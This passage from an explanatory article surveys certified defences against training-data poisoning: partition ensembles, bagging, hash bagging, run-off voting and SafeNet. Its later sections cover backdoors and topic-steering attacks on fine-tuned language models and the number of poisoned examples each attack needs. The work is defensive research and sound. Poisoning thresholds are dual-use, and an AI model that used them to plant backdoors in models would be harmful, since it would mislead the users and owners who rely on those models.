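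Nine changes are also far fewer than in the targeted attacks described earlier, which typically altered 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, counted as 1,000 changes. No certificate from 50 members can cover that many. The defence might still stop such an attack, because the certificate assumes that a single bad example gives the attacker full control of a member. However, if the 500 poisoned pictures are spread over 50 parts, each part of 1,000 pictures contains about ten of them. That is the same 1% as before the split, so splitting the data helps little if the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned pictures.

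Splitting might help more against attacks that depend on the number of poisoned examples, such as the gibberish backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, which needed more than 100 poisoned documents. Ten models trained on separate tenths of the text would each receive about 25 of 250 poisoned documents. If a model trained on a tenth of the text still needs roughly as many poisoned documents to learn the backdoor, none of the ten would learn it. This is a prediction from their results. Splitting would also leave the owner with ten models, each trained on much less text.

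### Sharing only what the attacker can't change

Members can share more of the data if the attacker can change only the labels. In a second version of their method, Levine and Feizi train one network on all the pictures, without labels, to extract useful features. Each member then learns to classify these features using only the labels in its own part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, the vote is right 89.0% of the time, twice as often as in the ordinary version, and half the test pictures tolerate 392 flipped labels. On traffic signs with 400 parts, the vote is right 95.8% of the time, and half the pictures tolerate 176 flips.

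All members here depend on the shared network, so an attacker who can also alter pictures can affect every member at once. The certificate then no longer applies.

Both versions assume that one bad label could change a member's prediction to anything, which is usually far too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many flipped labels each member withstands and adds this to the count. For very wide neural networks, this gives much larger certificates, and a few parts with robust members can do better than many parts. The paper also finds that partitioning doesn't always make full use of a network design's own robustness. So the high numbers of parts in the table above may partly reflect the proof's worst-case assumption about members.

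*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learning method needs n clean examples to be accurate, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. DPA comes close to this limit if its members learn as efficiently as possible, because the data can be divided into N/n parts that are each just large enough, and the attacker has to corrupt a substantial share of them. With 50,000 pictures and a method that needs 1,000, the limit would be some tens of poisoned pictures.

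The paper proves the conjecture only in several special cases. If the conjecture holds generally, a better voting rule could gain only a constant factor, so large improvements would have to come from models that need fewer examples. Pretraining is the obvious way to get such models, but the ensemble members then usually share the pretrained network and its flaws.

### Bagging with small samples

Bagging trains each member on a random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement, and lets the members vote, as a random forest does. Battista Biggio and colleagues proposed it as a defence against poisoning in 2011 but did not prove how much poison it withstands. Jia, Cao and Gong proved a bound on that amount in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020).

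Smaller samples expose fewer members to each poisoned picture. In the random forest described earlier, each sample was as large as the training set, so a poisoned picture reached about 63 trees out of 100. For one of their tests on digits, Jia, Cao and Gong drew only 100 of the 60,000 pictures for each member. If an attacker poisons 100 pictures, about 85% of such samples contain no poisoned pictures.

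Let p₁ be the share of all possible members that predict the winning class, and p₂ the share that predict the runner-up. If the attacker alters r of the n training examples, a sample of s examples contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − r/n)^s. In the worst case, every member with such a sample switches from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by twice this probability. The prediction therefore stands as long as

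2·[1 − (1 − r/n)^s] < p₁ − p₂

With 60,000 training examples and a lead of 0.7, the ensemble tolerates 257 altered examples if each member trains on a sample of 100, but only 51 if each trains on a sample of 500. Larger samples make the members more accurate, which widens the lead, but they also contain more poisoned examples. Jia, Cao and Gong prove that no larger certificate is possible without knowing more about the learning method.

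Nobody can train a model on every possible sample, so they trained 1,000 and used the votes to calculate a cautious lower bound for p₁ and upper bound for p₂. If the bounds don't separate the two classes, the ensemble abstains. Because the bounds are estimates from 1,000 models, the certificates are probabilistic, but the chance that all those for the 10,000 test pictures are correct is at least 99.9%. With samples of 100, the ensemble's prediction was correct and certified against 100 poisoned examples for 91.1% of the test digits.

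An altered example counts once in this figure and twice in DPA, so the two papers' numbers aren't directly comparable. Levine and Feizi say DPA gives larger median certificates on digits and CIFAR-10. Bagging, though, needs no fixed seeds, because p₁ and p₂ already account for randomness in training. Its CIFAR-10 certificates improved a good deal when the members used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, but this assumes that nobody had poisoned the pretrained network.

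### One attack on many predictions

The proof for bagging also assumes that the attacker does not choose the poison to fit the samples. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies ensembles whose samples are fixed and known to the attacker. With 50 samples of 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, each picture is in one sample on average, but by chance about two dozen pictures are in six or more. Five well-chosen pictures can therefore be in the training samples of more than half the members.

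Hash bagging replaces random sampling with hash functions, each of which divides the data into parts as in DPA. If the developer wants more members than there are parts, a second hash function divides the same data again. Each training example is in only one part per hash function, so none can be used to train an unusually large number of members. When one hash function is enough, the method is the same as DPA.

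Chen and colleagues also improved how the certificates are counted. Certificates for single predictions allow for a different poisoned training set for every test picture, but a real attacker poisons the data only once. Suppose the attacker can corrupt three members. One prediction changes only if members 1 to 3 are all corrupted, and another only if members 4 to 6 are. Neither prediction is certified against three corrupted members, but the attacker can change only one of them.

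A collective certificate takes this into account. A solver finds the choice of corrupted members that changes the most predictions at once, and the rest count as safe. An exact search over 10,000 pictures takes too long, so Chen and colleagues divided the pictures into small groups and added up the worst case for each. The resulting number of safe predictions is lower than the exact one but still valid.

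The table shows the share of test pictures that an ensemble of 50 members was guaranteed to classify correctly after an attack. A budget of five lets the attacker add or remove five training pictures.

| Data | Attacker's budget | Ordinary bagging | Hash bagging, single certificates | Hash bagging, collective certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 5 | 0% | 86.4% | 87.2% |
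| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 10 | 0% | 82.5% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0% | 58.6% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0% | 47.1% | 51.1% |

Hash bagging accounts for most of the improvement. The zeros mean that nothing could be proved about ordinary bagging, not that an attack made every prediction wrong. The collective certificate adds between one and four percentage points here without reducing accuracy, because it changes only the calculation.

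However, it doesn't show which predictions are safe. A guarantee that 51.1% of answers will stay correct is useful to an owner who cares about total errors, for instance in sorting photographs, but a borrower who wants to know whether poisoning could have changed one decision still needs a certificate for that decision.

### A run-off between two classes

A plain vote ignores the scores that members give to the classes they didn't choose. Suppose seven members classify a picture and three choose cat, two dog, one fox and one horse. If one corrupted member switches from cat to dog, dog wins. But the members that chose fox and horse also scored cat and dog, and if both scored cat higher, cat leads dog five to two when the two classes are compared head to head.

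*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a two-round vote. The first round is an ordinary vote that selects the two leading classes. In the second, every member votes for whichever of these two it scores higher. In the example, the attacker now needs at least two poisoned training examples.

The certificate is harder to calculate because the attacker has more ways to change the result. The attacker can turn voters towards the runner-up in the second round, knock the winner out in the first, or replace the runner-up with a class that does better against the winner. The last can involve taking votes away from the runner-up. Rezaei and colleagues calculate the minimum number of poisoned examples each route needs and take the smallest.

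They combined the run-off with DPA and with Finite Aggregation. The latter, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), is a variant of DPA that trains more members and uses each example in several of them according to a fixed scheme. Adding the run-off to Finite Aggregation raised the share of test pictures with correct, certified predictions by up to 4.8 percentage points on digits, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on traffic signs. In some cases, DPA with a run-off did better than Finite Aggregation without one, using about a thirty-second of the training compute.

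The run-off may slightly reduce accuracy when there is no attack, because some members rank the two leading classes badly. It also can't help with two-class problems such as loan approval, where the second round would repeat the first.

### One vote for each data owner

A hash spreads the data evenly, which is a disadvantage if all the poison comes from one source. Suppose 20 hospitals contribute 2,500 records each and one of them is malicious. If a hash divides the 50,000 records among 50 members, every member gets about 50 poisoned records. If each hospital trains its own model instead, 19 of the 20 models are clean.

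*SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) applied this to organisations that want to train a joint model without revealing their data to each other. The usual approach is secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique that lets several servers train a model on data none of them can read. It keeps the data private but also hides any poison in it. When a single model was trained jointly on the data of 20 owners, one malicious owner could plant a backdoor that worked every time, or carry out a targeted attack that worked more than 83% of the time.

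In SafeNet, each owner trains a model on its own data and sends it to the servers in encrypted shares, along with some test data. The servers exclude models with low accuracy on the combined test data, and the remaining models vote. A malicious owner can submit any model, which is a stronger attack than poisoning some examples, but the owner still gets only one vote. A backdoored model that works well on ordinary inputs would normally pass the accuracy check.

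Chaudhari and colleagues report that SafeNet withstood attacks in which up to nine of the 20 owners were malicious, while keeping accuracy comparable to joint training. It also trained one neural network 39 times faster than an existing four-server system and exchanged 36 times less data, because most of the training happens outside the encrypted computation.

How much nine malicious owners can achieve depends on the other 11. With two classes, all 11 honest models have to be right to outvote nine coordinated opponents, because one mistake produces a ten-to-ten tie. If honest models are each right 95% of the time and err independently, all 11 are right on 57% of inputs. If they are each right only 80% of the time, that falls to 9%, though with five malicious owners the vote would still be right 84% of the time. Small or unusual data sets therefore make the ensemble easier to poison as well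 as less accurate.

Federated learning can use the same principle with groups of clients instead of single owners. The server trains several merged models, each with a different group, and combines their predictions by voting. Suppose 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious. With groups of ten, about 82% of the merged models have no malicious client, but with groups of 50 only about 36% do. Group size plays the same role as sample size in bagging. Chaudhari and colleagues compared SafeNet with an earlier ensemble method for federated learning and found that SafeNet gave stronger certificates, even when the owners had different kinds of data.

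If the developer doesn't know where the poison comes from, they could divide the data by a detector's suspicion scores instead of by owner. Suppose an attacker adds 200 poisoned examples to data for 50 members, and the developer uses the scores to send 190 of them to five members reserved for suspicious examples. The other ten reach at most ten more members, so at least 35 remain clean, whereas splitting the data evenly among all 50 would have left hardly any clean.

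The ordinary DPA certificate would still apply if the detector was fixed beforehand and assesses each example separately. If it compares examples with one another, a poisoned example can change where clean ones go, and the proof fails. The added protection would depend entirely on the detector, so only the ordinary certificate would hold against an attacker who knows how to avoid suspicion.

### Five hundred language models

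Certificates are harder to obtain for models that write text, because each word depends on the ones before it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the members vote on one token at a time, and all of them then continue from the winning token.

They also distinguish between changing an answer and forcing a particular one. Suppose 20 members give ten votes to one token, six to another and four to a third. An attacker who corrupts three of the leader's voters can put the second token ahead, nine to seven. Making a fourth token win when it has no votes takes six corrupted members, five from the leader and one from the second token. Forcing a specific harmful answer can therefore take many more poisoned examples than changing some word.

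The largest experiment used 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing among 150 software tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided these into 500 parts of 100 examples and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on each part. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to produce a different valid tool call. That is practically the maximum for 500 members, so the members agreed almost unanimously on at least half the cases. The comparison doesn't include one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it doesn't show how much dividing the data reduced accuracy.

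The ensemble took 150 seconds to answer on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Using five hundred processors in parallel would remove the delay without reducing the computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

The certificates for ordinary conversation are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker split human preferences between answers into 20 parts and used them to fine-tune three models with one to four billion parameters. With one poisoned example, they could guarantee on average only about the first six tokens of an answer. With nine, they could guarantee the first token for 46% of prompts with one model, 23% with another and 10% with the third. A run-off raised these figures to 62%, 54% and 42%. An answer can begin in many acceptable ways, so the members' votes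 scatter and the margins are small even without an attack.

Actual attacks were much less effective than these certificates would suggest. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data so that the models would bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. In the most successful attack, a single model did so 48.9% of the time and the ensemble 5.7%. For the other two models, the highest rates fell from 40.5% to 2.9% and from 13.3% to 1.1%.

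It isn't clear how much of this protection comes from dividing the data. Each part still contained about 10% poison if the poisoned examples were spread evenly. The members may have learned the attack less well because each had fewer examples. But the attacks also worked less than half the time on average against a single model, and a vote can suppress an occasional output even among models trained on the same data. Comparing the ensemble with 20 models all trained on the full poisoned data would separate the two effects.

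All the members in these experiments start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining would be in all 500 copies. The certificates don't protect against this because they cover only the fine-tuning data. Dividing the pretraining data as well would extend the protection to pretraining, but it would require pretraining a separate model on each part, with only a fraction of the text.
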